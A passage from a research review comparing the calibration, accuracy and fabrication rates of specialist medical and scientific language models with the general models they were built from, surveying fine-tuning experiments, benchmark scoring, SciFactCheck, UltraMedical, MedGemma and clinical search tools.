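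In law, Escher and colleagues test whether a chatbot stays within a professional boundary. Their large automated analysis does not grade whether the advice was correct, and the attorneys who did assess quality reviewed only ten transcripts each. Li and colleagues have a narrower focus, testing a detector for advice rather than the assistant that gives it. None of these evaluations tests both a specialist and its base model on in-domain and adjacent questions and records a confidence for each answer. The legal and financial evaluations also lack a sample of what lawyers or bankers type into such tools at work, so a law firm or bank that wants to run this test will have to start with its own logs.

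## How specialised training changes a model's confidence

No one has yet run the full comparison, so the best evidence on causes comes from experiments that change one part of a model's training and hold the rest fixed. Most of these experiments measured accuracy but not confidence. They are still indirect evidence about calibration, because a model becomes overconfident if its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same.

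### Training on facts the base model lacks

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, often questions with sample answers. The developer of a cardiology model wants to use fine-tuning to add facts that the base model lacks. Researchers had long suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the facts it needs.

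Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

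The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, but it got wrong many questions it had previously answered reliably. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of those questions correctly after early stopping and 55.8% after full training.

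Across all the training sets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3K-8.3U$$

For types of question absent from the training, the formula for accuracy was 36.2 + 3.2*K* − 3.0*U*, where *K* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places therefore led to more errors on questions such as who founded an organisation. Each unknown fact did only about a third as much damage on these questions as on the types included in the training. This suggests that a specialist model could become less accurate outside its field, but without declining more there than inside it.

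Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that when a question is beyond a model, it falls back on the kind of answer that went with unfamiliar examples in its training. The model can't learn to connect those examples' questions to their answers, but it can reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among them. In one experiment with Llama 2, the correct option for every unfamiliar training question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

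In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data with "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The researchers also trained a control model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random, and how often it gave that reply did not vary with familiarity.

On this account, a professional training set that always supplies a full answer would teach the model to give full answers to unfamiliar questions by default. The cardiology assistant's confident reply about pregnancy would be an example. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. But Kang and colleagues did not test a professional model, and a base model may guess on the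 same question too. Specialisation makes the guessing worse only if the base model had been trained to hedge or decline.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam on which students do best by never leaving a blank. A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, the guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), so it is worthwhile only when

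$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of three points makes 0.75 the break-even probability. With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile.

Scoring models only on accuracy can rank the less reliable one higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then tested a safeguard on four leading general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Without it, when the prompt set stakes equivalent to a three-point penalty for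 each wrong answer, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Those results show which behaviour the scoring rewards, but not that it changes a model. Kang and colleagues tested this by training models with rewards of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained when doing so earned 0.

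General models are also scored on exam accuracy, so this scoring alone can't explain why a specialist would be worse than its base model. It could if the specialist's developer gives exam accuracy more weight than the base model's developer did. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani et al., 2025) lists higher scores on specialist benchmarks among the main aims of specialised training, and many of the medical benchmarks it uses are multiple-choice tests.

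Kalai and colleagues also help explain errors on rare facts. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Extra cardiology text would repeat many cardiology facts, while facts about pregnancy might stay as rare as before. The specialist model would then become more accurate on cardiology but not on pregnancy. If its confidence rose on both, the gap between in-domain and adjacent calibration could widen.

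### Forgetting facts and habits

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested other facts that the model had reliably produced before training. In the smallest model, accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Final accuracy was 78.0% with the unknown facts included and 95.8% without them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect of unknown facts with open-domain instruction data, which is closer to what developers use.

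Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model had acquired a general habit of answering or whether the new facts had overwritten old ones. They taught it the countries of invented places, some with names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. A general habit of answering should do equal damage in both cases, but with a million new facts, the invented names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the researchers also mixed names and codes in two proportions. The loss grew with the resemblance to real names, from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures and 10.3 for full names.

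They explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a table in which each subject has a vector, and similar subjects have similar vectors. Learning that subject *j* has answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an older subject *h* by

$$\delta_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, *u* denotes the answer vectors, *ū* is their average weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities, and *k* denotes the subject vectors. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The model loses the old fact if this push is larger than the right answer's lead, so the facts with the smallest leads are lost first.

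If drug names behave like place names, training a model on new facts about one ACE inhibitor could damage what it had stored about another. Cardiology facts in the training set would be safe because training reinforces them. Facts about the same drugs in pregnancy would not be reinforced, and facts about tenancy law would be too different to be affected much. This is the clearest reason to expect specialised training to be particularly harmful to answers on questions adjacent to the specialty, but the experiments used place names and small models.

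Tanwar and colleagues compared medical models with related general models to see what medical training changes internally. They found that largely the same internal units were active in both when the models processed biomedical articles, and that the weights were very similar. Training added new material mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. In the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, it mainly strengthened what was already there.

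Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of old facts also occurs in the feed-forward layers. When only those layers could change, the model learned 94% of the new facts and its accuracy on old ones dropped to 78%, as in ordinary training. When only the attention layers could change, it learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. A small overall change in a specialist's weights is therefore weak evidence that it has kept its earlier knowledge, since the change may be in layers where it can displace facts.

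Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to admit uncertainty. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned for one domain still carries internal signals that distinguish what it can answer from what it can't, but its answers no longer express the difference. The researchers returned a small group of internal units to their earlier values and adjusted others to fit. This restored much of the model's lost honesty about what it didn't know, with little effect on the specialist task, which suggests that training had not erased the signals. Token probabilities may therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones, so they are worth checking when a model's wording is always confident.

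Some specialised models never received the general developer's training in how to answer users, so they had no habits from it to lose. The developers of Aloe, a family of medical models, started from raw pretrained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, while the developers of MediPhi started from a finished chat model. When Tanwar and colleagues removed the main changes that fine-tuning had made, the Llama-based Aloe's average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3%, while MediPhi's fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%. This is probably because Aloe lost its ability to follow instructions along with its medical training. Comparing a model like Aloe with the finished chat version of its base therefore measures the combined effect of medical material and a different developer's chat training.

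### A professional tone: the SciFactCheck study

Training can make a model's wording more confident without changing what it can answer. Many developers train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. A specialist model also learns from journal articles, court judgments or company reports, whose writers are assertive about things they have checked, and it can copy that style when its own claims haven't been checked.

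*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, has one prompt for each of 2,500 concepts, with 500 each from engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social sciences, and the humanities. Each of 18 models wrote a 200-word paragraph about every concept and then listed references for it. Seven of the models were scientific specialists, and the researchers compared each with the general model it came from.

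The researchers measured three things besides factual support. A language tool rated how certain the wording was, from 1 to 6. They used the average log probability of the tokens to measure the model's internal confidence. A citation score from 0 to 1 depended on how many references matched the title of a real publication in the Crossref database.

Overall, the specialist models were less confident internally than the general models but more assertive in their wording. Median internal confidence corresponds to an average token probability of about 86% for specialists and 88% for general models. Median certainty of wording, on a six-point scale, was 4.869 for specialists and 4.837 for general models. With thousands of paragraphs, both differences were statistically significant, but few readers would notice the 0.03-point difference in wording.

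The pairs show a less consistent pattern. Each table entry gives the base model's figure, then the specialist's. The figures for token probability and wording are medians, and the citation scores are means.

| Specialist (base model) | Token probability | Certainty of wording | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7B (Tulu-2-7B) | 85% → 80% | 4.812 → 4.854 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B (Qwen2.5-7B) | 89% → 85% | 4.845 → 4.806 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
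| S1-Base-8B (Qwen3-8B) | 91% → 87% | 4.892 → 4.940 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| OpenScholar-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | 70% → 69% | 4.821 → 4.820 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | 89% → 91% | 4.860 → 4.845 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| S1-Base-32B (Qwen3-32B) | 86% → 90% | 4.877 → 4.898 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| SciTulu-70B (Tulu-2-70B) | 82% → 85% | 4.826 → 4.839 | 0.30 → 0.18 |

Only SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B became both less confident internally and more assertive in wording. Internal confidence fell in the four smaller specialists and rose in the three larger ones. Wording became more assertive in four of the seven and less assertive in two, and it didn't change significantly in OpenScholar. The headline finding therefore describes the pooled group, and a buyer can't assume it holds for a particular specialist.

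The citation score fell in all seven pairs, making it the most consistent result. It combines the share of references that are real with the number of real ones, up to a target of five, so it isn't a rate of fabrication. A model that lists twelve references, four of them real, scores 0.47, while a model that lists a single real reference scores 0.33 despite fabricating nothing. Every specialist listed fewer references on average than its base model, so some of the decline may come from shorter lists. S1-Base-32B gave no usable references for 304 prompts, compared with 3 for its base model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training had made it less likely to abstain. The two Tulu 7B models often just copied the example references in the prompt.

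SciLitLLM1.5-14B is easier to compare with its base model because it listed almost as many references, an average of 5.5 against 5.7. Its citation score was still lower, which suggests that it invented a somewhat larger share of its references. The score also does not measure relevance. In a manual check of 115 references from two models, 35 were real, and 10 of those were unrelated to the concept.

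Factual support is harder to judge. When the researchers checked each claim against a review article on the concept, specialists did worse in five pairs and about the same in the two Tulu pairs. This automatic check agreed with human annotators barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). A second check, against web search results, agreed better (kappa 0.27) but covered only three pairs. The specialist did worse in one, better in another and almost the same in the third.

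SciFactCheck also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare the confidence of each answer with its correctness. The study of medical jargon that found UltraMedical overconfident comes closer to measuring calibration. Abu Ahmad and colleagues didn't define a scope for each specialist, so their results can't show whether the problem is worse on adjacent questions. Both kinds of confidence stayed roughly level across the five fields, although much of the specialists' training came from the natural sciences and medicine.

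### How a retrieval product fails

A specialist product built on retrieval can fail on questions just outside its specialty even if nobody has changed its model's weights. The search software typically converts the question and every passage in the collection into vectors, ranks the passages by similarity to the question, and gives the model the top few. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the software returns the nearest passages even when none of them contains the answer.

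If a doctor asks a cardiology product about lisinopril in pregnancy, and the product searches only documents on heart disease, the closest match may be a passage on lisinopril doses in heart failure. The model can say that the passage doesn't answer the question, but it can also treat the passage as if it did, or answer from its weights and cite the passage anyway. In either of the last two cases, the citation leads to a real document that doesn't support the claim. Checking that each source exists would miss this error, and the doctor may trust the answer more because the source is real.

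Perplexity's Sonar, a general model with web search, had a similar profile in SciFactCheck. Of all 18 models, it had the highest citation score, 0.45, but the lowest factual support when checked against the review articles. It also had the lowest support of the eight models checked against web results, and its wording was the second most assertive. The review-article result may be partly unfair to Sonar, because a claim from a good web page counts as unsupported if the review article doesn't mention it. OpenScholar, which also uses retrieval, did better than its base model on the web check but worse on the review-article check and on citations. Its developers had also fine-tuned it, so the effects of retrieval and fine-tuning can't be separated.

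A tester can isolate the effect of a missing document by taking in-domain questions that the product answers well, deleting the passages that contain the answers, and asking the questions again. The questions and the model stay the same, so any rise in unsupported claims comes from the missing passages.

### Are specialist models just small, old or badly trained?

Many published specialised models are small and built on general models that have since been replaced, so they would compare badly with the newest general model even if specialisation did no harm. Comparing each one with its own base model avoids most of this problem, because both are the same size and usually of the same generation. In SciFactCheck, citation scores were lower than the base model's in pairs with 7 billion parameters and in one pair with 70 billion, so neither size nor age explains that result. Size does seem to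 matter for internal confidence, which fell only in the smaller specialised models.

Comparing paired models can't rule out poor training as an explanation. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists differ in training method, in the quality of their training data and in how much general text their developers mixed in. Controlled experiments address this problem better. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model using the same settings, with and without unknown facts, and only the version trained on unknown facts lost facts it already knew. Their test with invented places was controlled more strictly, since the number of facts and the form of training were identical and only the names differed.

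Poor training may still be part of the cause. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, training on facts the model did not already know did little harm when it stopped early, but by then the model had learned few of them. A developer who wants the model to learn new facts has a reason to train for longer, which is when the harm appears. MedGemma-27B was better calibrated than its base model on the Spanish medical examination, so specialised training does not always harm calibration.

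The controlled experiments used short factual questions and mostly small models, while the studies of real specialist models did not control the training. A researcher could connect the two kinds of study by training two copies of one model in the same way, one on professional text and the other on an equal amount of general text, and comparing their calibration on in-domain and adjacent questions.

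## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Medicine suits this comparison because many developers of medical models publish the weights, so anyone can run a medical model alongside the general model it was built from. Google, for example, built MedGemma from its general model Gemma 3, in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the training data include medical text, question-answer pairs, and images from radiology, pathology, ophthalmology and dermatology. The medical models UltraMedical, OpenBioLLM and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B come from Meta's Llama 3 family.

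Medical training has raised accuracy in some of these pairs and lowered it in others, and its effect on calibration is also mixed. Medical models fabricated more than general ones in several comparisons, but the models with the largest reported gap differ greatly in size as well as in training.

### Accuracy

MedGemma outperformed its base model, Gemma 3, on every text-only health benchmark Google tried, according to a copy of its model card on the site AlphaNeural. On MedQA, which consists mainly of US medical licensing questions, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 64.4%, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3 of the same size. Sellergren and colleagues (2025) also report in *MedGemma Technical Report* that MedGemma beats other models of similar size.

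On the Spanish specialist examination, however, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 2.3 points less accurate than its base model. The two results are compatible because the smaller model started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. MedGemma was also trained on medical question-answer pairs, which may be more like the established benchmarks than like a Spanish examination.

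An earlier comparison that Testoni and Calixto cite tried to avoid this problem by using tests that were probably absent from the medical models' training data. On case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenBioLLM-8B answered 30% correctly, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model of the same family and size, answered 64.3%. The 70-billion-parameter versions scored almost the same on cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, at 66.4% for OpenBioLLM and 65% for the general model. The medical models mostly did worse, especially on tasks that depend less on medical knowledge. The 8B medical model's much lower score may partly reflect a weaker ability to follow the test's instructions.

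Testoni and Calixto found the opposite pattern by size. The small medical model they tested, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B in eight of eleven specialties. The large one, OpenBioLLM-70B, beat Llama-3.1-70B in only four. Both medical models were built from the older Llama 3, which may explain the large model's deficit, but the small model did better despite the same disadvantage. Size alone can't explain why one 8-billion-parameter medical model did well and another did badly, so a buyer has to test the particular model.

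In *Truth, Trust, and Trouble*, Azeez, Ali and colleagues tested two medical models and the general model Mistral-7B on more than 1,000 health questions. The medical model AlpaCare-13B was the most accurate, but it is nearly twice Mistral's size and was built from Llama rather than Mistral, so its lead doesn't measure what medical training added.

The prompt can also change the result. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested both sizes of MedGemma on 4,183 medical examination questions and 1,000 questions about research abstracts. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 5.7% compared with asking for a direct answer, and adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered it. They didn't test Gemma 3 with the same prompts, so the base model might have lost as much accuracy. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *medgemma 1.5 4b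 it* page, though, MedGemma may be more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma 3. A fair comparison uses the same prompt for both models, but testers should repeat it with a few other prompts in case the first one suits one model better.

### Overconfidence about medical words

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, by Darin Keng and Zhewei Sun, gives the closest look at calibration in a matched pair. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, the same model after further training on medical text, so both have the same design and number of parameters.

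Their questions come from a collection of terms in patients' health records. In the first task, the model is given a term in a sentence from a record and picks its definition from five options. The wrong options are definitions of other terms with similar meanings. One wrong option for "aorta", for example, describes the large vein that returns blood from the head. In the second task, the model decides whether a term is jargon in its context, meaning a specialised term that a layperson would probably not understand.

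| Task | Questions | Chance | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The 95% intervals overlap on the first task, so the two-point difference may be due to chance. They don't overlap on the second task, where UltraMedical did barely better than random guessing. The general model stayed ahead when Keng and Sun reworded the questions, removed an instruction to act as a clinical assistant, or reversed the order of "yes" and "no".

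In plots of confidence against accuracy for both tasks, the general model's curve was closer to perfect calibration. UltraMedical was less accurate than its confidence implied, particularly where confidence was high. A doctor who checked only its low-confidence answers would miss many of its errors.

On the jargon task, the general model was right and UltraMedical wrong on 368 terms, and the reverse was true on 197. In 367 of those 368 errors, UltraMedical called an ordinary term jargon. The general model nearly always mistook jargon for ordinary language, as when it read "dressings" in a note about surgery in the everyday sense.

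UltraMedical was also surer of its mistakes. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. If *m* is the margin between the logits of two options, the probability of the preferred option is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

In these errors, the mean margin was 3.04 for UltraMedical (a probability of about 95%) and 1.64 for the general model (about 84%). UltraMedical assigned a 99.7% probability, a margin of 5.88, to the word "elevated" being jargon in a sentence about the heart's demand for oxygen.

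Some of these errors depend on a debatable label. Experts had marked every term in the collection as hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used an automatic comparison to relabel terms as ordinary if their medical definitions closely resembled everyday ones. UltraMedical was therefore marked wrong for calling "vaccination" jargon, though that answer arguably fits the experts' original label. This weakens the result on the jargon task, where nearly all of UltraMedical's extra errors are of this type. It doesn't affect the definition task, because those answers come from an established medical vocabulary, and UltraMedical was overconfident there too.

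To find the source of the bias, the researchers broke each model's output into contributions from 1,056 internal components. Mostly the same components mattered in both models, as Tanwar and colleagues found in other medical models. UltraMedical relied more on a few that pushed it towards the answer "jargon". One of these was among the most useful components for choosing definitions, so the training seems to have strengthened a component that helps with one medical task but misleads the model on another.

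The researchers then learned new weights for the components from 1,200 training examples, without changing the rest of the model. This raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1%. The new weights corrected 270 terms wrongly labelled as jargon but caused 146 new errors in which jargon was labelled as non-jargon. UltraMedical remained 2.7 points behind the general model's original score, although the paper's abstract describes the gap as closed. Its accuracy on the definition task rose only from 74.1% to 74.2%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't establish that its confidence became more trustworthy.

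The questions in both tasks are medical, so this is evidence of overconfidence inside UltraMedical's domain. Keng and Sun built a similar jargon test from materials science abstracts, but ran only the general model on it. They acknowledge that one pair of models can't separate the effect of medical text from that of other features of UltraMedical's training. They tried to train a controlled version themselves, but the results weren't reliable enough to use.

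### Calibration across specialties and types of question

Other pairs give mixed results. MedGemma-27B was better calibrated than its base model on the Spanish examination. On the licensing questions used by Omar and colleagues, OpenBioLLM was clearly overconfident, while its base model, Llama-3-70B, was slightly underconfident. These differences may come partly from how calibration was measured, because the MedGemma figures are based on token probabilities and the OpenBioLLM figures on stated confidence.

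Testoni and Calixto compared several sources of confidence on the same questions, and neither their medical models nor their reasoning models consistently had better calibration or discrimination than the general ones. The source of confidence mattered more. The best overall was their measure of agreement between repeated answers, called semantic entropy. If $q_k$ is the share of the ten answers that choose option *k*, the formula is

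$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

If all ten answers agree, *H* is zero. If six give one option, three another and one a third, *H* is about 0.90, which indicates much less confidence. This measure worked well for nearly every model, including one with only 3 billion parameters. A hospital that already has a medical model may therefore improve its confidence scores more by changing how it measures confidence than by changing the model. However, generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

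Token probabilities did worse in this study, perhaps because the researchers computed them over each model's whole long answer but graded only the letter of the chosen option.

They also sorted the questions into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definition, and found that calibration and discrimination depended on both the specialty and the type of question. If a test of adjacent questions uses mostly definitions for cardiology and mostly treatment decisions for pregnancy, a difference in calibration between the two sets could come from the type of question. The tester should use a similar mix of types in both sets or compare only questions of the same type. Comparing the specialist with its base model removes the part of the difference that affects both models equally. But if medical training helps more with definitions than with treatment, the part of the difference it causes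 will remain.

### Fabrication

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) reviews a comparison in which general models gave a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers and medical models 51.3%. People readily quote such figures on fabrication, but they are among the hardest to interpret because "hallucination" covers wrong or unsupported answers in general, including ones in which the model invented no source or finding.

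The comparison covered seven general and four medical models. General models did better than medical models in 27 of the 28 possible pairings (Mann-Whitney U = 27). The difference between the groups was consistent, but the researchers did not match the models by size or compare each medical model with its base model.

The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, which reached 87.6% without special prompting. The medical models included MedGemma and smaller, older models made from early versions of Llama, some with 13 billion parameters. Scores in the medical group ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. A hospital choosing between those particular products could use the result, but the models in the two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so the 25-point gap between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. Alshahrani and Behzad suggest that narrow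 training causes models to overfit and then invent things, which is possible, but the comparison didn't test that explanation.

The Med-HALT benchmark includes tasks that require a model to recall exact sources. One task gives the model the identification number of a paper in PubMed, the main database of medical research, and requires the title. Another gives it a title and requires the web address. A model without access to the database can rarely produce the correct address, so its answer is usually either "I don't know" or a made-up address. Other tasks use nonsensical medical questions, or multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed.

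Med-HALT's own scoring gives one point for a right answer and deducts 0.25 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of *L*, guessing gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 20% here. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model can gain points on this hallucination test by guessing blindly.

In this comparison, step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the tests of that method. In their abstract, Alshahrani and Behzad describe this as a reduction in hallucinations of up to 86.4%, which is a different and much stronger claim. The same kind of prompt doesn't always help, since Sadanandan and Behzadan found that it made MedGemma less accurate on examination questions. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing,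 which extra medical facts would not necessarily fix.

Models that read medical images show a similar contrast. *MedVH*, a benchmark that uses six types of task to expose hallucinations in these models, found that those further trained on small medical datasets did better than general models on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more. A vendor could therefore truthfully report higher accuracy for a model that invents more findings. Image models may differ from text models, but in the seven science pairs in SciFactCheck, all of them text models, the science models also had lower citation scores than their base models.

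*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether models can detect fabrications, using 10,000 medical questions, each paired with a hallucinated answer. When the prompt supplied the relevant medical knowledge, general models could outperform medical ones. Letting models reply "not sure" also improved precision, the share of flagged answers that really were hallucinated. A general model may therefore be at least as good as a medical one in retrieval products, which give the model documents and rely on it to detect when they don't support an answer. The result is only weak evidence of how often either kind of model fabricates, because the test measures how well models recognise hallucinated answers they are given.

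### From one specialty to another

Adjacent questions put to a cardiology assistant often belong to another medical specialty. The closest study to this situation is *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, in which Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on one specialty and tested them on others. They built S-MedQA, a set of more than 24,000 examination questions labelled by specialty, and used it to fine-tune eight open models. They tested the models on cardiology, gastroenterology, infectious diseases, neurology, paediatrics, and obstetrics and gynaecology.

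Training on one specialty often improved scores in others. Llama 3.1 answered 64.0% of the cardiology questions correctly before fine-tuning and 69.3% after training on cardiology. The same training raised its gastroenterology score by more, from 67.5% to at least 76%. Neurology training data worked best for cardiology questions. No model consistently did best when the training and test specialties were the same.

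The exact ranking deserves little weight because the tests were small, with only 80 different questions in cardiology and 83 in gastroenterology. Yan and colleagues put each question to the models with its options in five different orders, which reduces bias from the position of the right answer but doesn't add medical content. With 80 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single score is about five percentage points, so neurology's lead over cardiology as training data could easily be due to chance. The broader finding that gains spread beyond the training specialty rests on several models and specialties.

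They also measured the probabilities the models gave to clinical terms before and after training. These rose in every specialty, whichever one the training covered. Their explanation is that fine-tuning mostly moved the models from general language towards medical language and added little knowledge of the specialty. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that facts a model has already learned are much easier to train on than new ones. Examination questions probably cover many facts that were in a general model's pretraining data. A developer who adds cardiology facts that are new to the model may see less benefit in neighbouring specialties, or the kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues found with similar names.

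Higher probabilities for medical terms could also make a model more confident. If a cardiology model's confidence on obstetrics questions rises more than its accuracy, it will become overconfident on them even though its accuracy has improved. But the probability of a term such as "preeclampsia" isn't the model's confidence in an answer, so the experiment doesn't show the effect on calibration.

Results from Testoni and Calixto allow a rougher comparison by distance. They took six common specialties from S-MedQA and five less common ones, such as occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science, from another collection. Averaging their accuracy figures within each group, with equal weight for each specialty, gives the following:

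| Specialties | General 8B | Medical 8B | General 70B | Medical 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six common | 62.4% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Five less common | 66.2% | 65.9% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

The small medical model led the model it was built from by about three and a half points in the common specialties but had no lead in the less common ones, as one would expect if medical training helped mainly with the core of the field. The large medical model showed the opposite pattern, trailing the model it was built from by about four points in the common specialties and matching it in the others.

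Neither pattern is strong evidence about distance, because the two groups of questions come from different collections and the medical and general models do not share exactly the same base. The small model's advantage may also arise because some of the questions were in its training data. S-MedQA takes some of its questions from the public training split of MedMCQA, a large set of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

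For a model such as MedGemma, whose declared scope is all of medicine, adjacent questions instead include how to code an operation for billing, whether a teenager can consent to treatment, or what dose of a human drug suits a dog. Clinical coding was one of the tasks in the earlier comparison where medical models mostly did worse than general ones, but that comparison measured task performance, not calibration.

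According to Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement, the developers took care to retain Gemma's non-medical abilities, and Sellergren and colleagues report that MedGemma keeps the general capabilities of Gemma 3. These reports suggest that MedGemma can still handle questions far from medicine, such as ordinary mathematics or translation. But a model can keep those abilities and still become overconfident about billing codes, because a question full of medical words may prompt the same assertive answer as a question about treatment.

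None of these studies measures the calibration of both a medical model and its base model on in-domain and adjacent questions. S-MedQA's training set already has the questions needed to do this for cardiology, with 3,000 on cardiology and 913 on obstetrics and gynaecology. A researcher could hold back 400 cardiology questions, fine-tune a general model on the other 2,600, and test the original and fine-tuned models on the held-back questions and 400 from obstetrics and gynaecology. Recording each model's confidence in every answer would give the four calibration errors needed for the difference in differences.

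Most obstetrics questions would still be further from cardiology than anything a cardiologist is likely to ask, so questions that belong to both specialties, like the one about lisinopril in pregnancy, would be better. Yan and colleagues' work is a starting point because they also labeled questions with an average of 1.55 specialties each. But only 69% of those labels were correct in their check, and they missed about half of the labels that experts had assigned, so a cardiologist and an obstetrician would need to choose the final set together.

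## Clinical search products compared with general models

Many clinicians use medical AI through a search product rather than a fine-tuned medical model. OpenEvidence, which answers questions from the medical literature, had 703,265 monthly users by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. A competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, draws on the medical reference work UpToDate. Their makers don't disclose how the products are built, so outsiders can't compare either one with its base model. Researchers have instead compared them with the leading general models, which tests each product as a whole.

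Two such comparisons appeared in June 2026, about two weeks apart, and reached opposite results.

### The two studies

On June 12, Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench prompts, and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into an internal version of GPT at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system.

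Twelve physicians graded the answers to the 100 queries on a scale of 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The article's *Peer Review File* (2026) gives average scores of 3.62 for Gemini, 3.54 for GPT, 3.52 for Claude, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Google's AI Overview, the free summary above ordinary search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical products.

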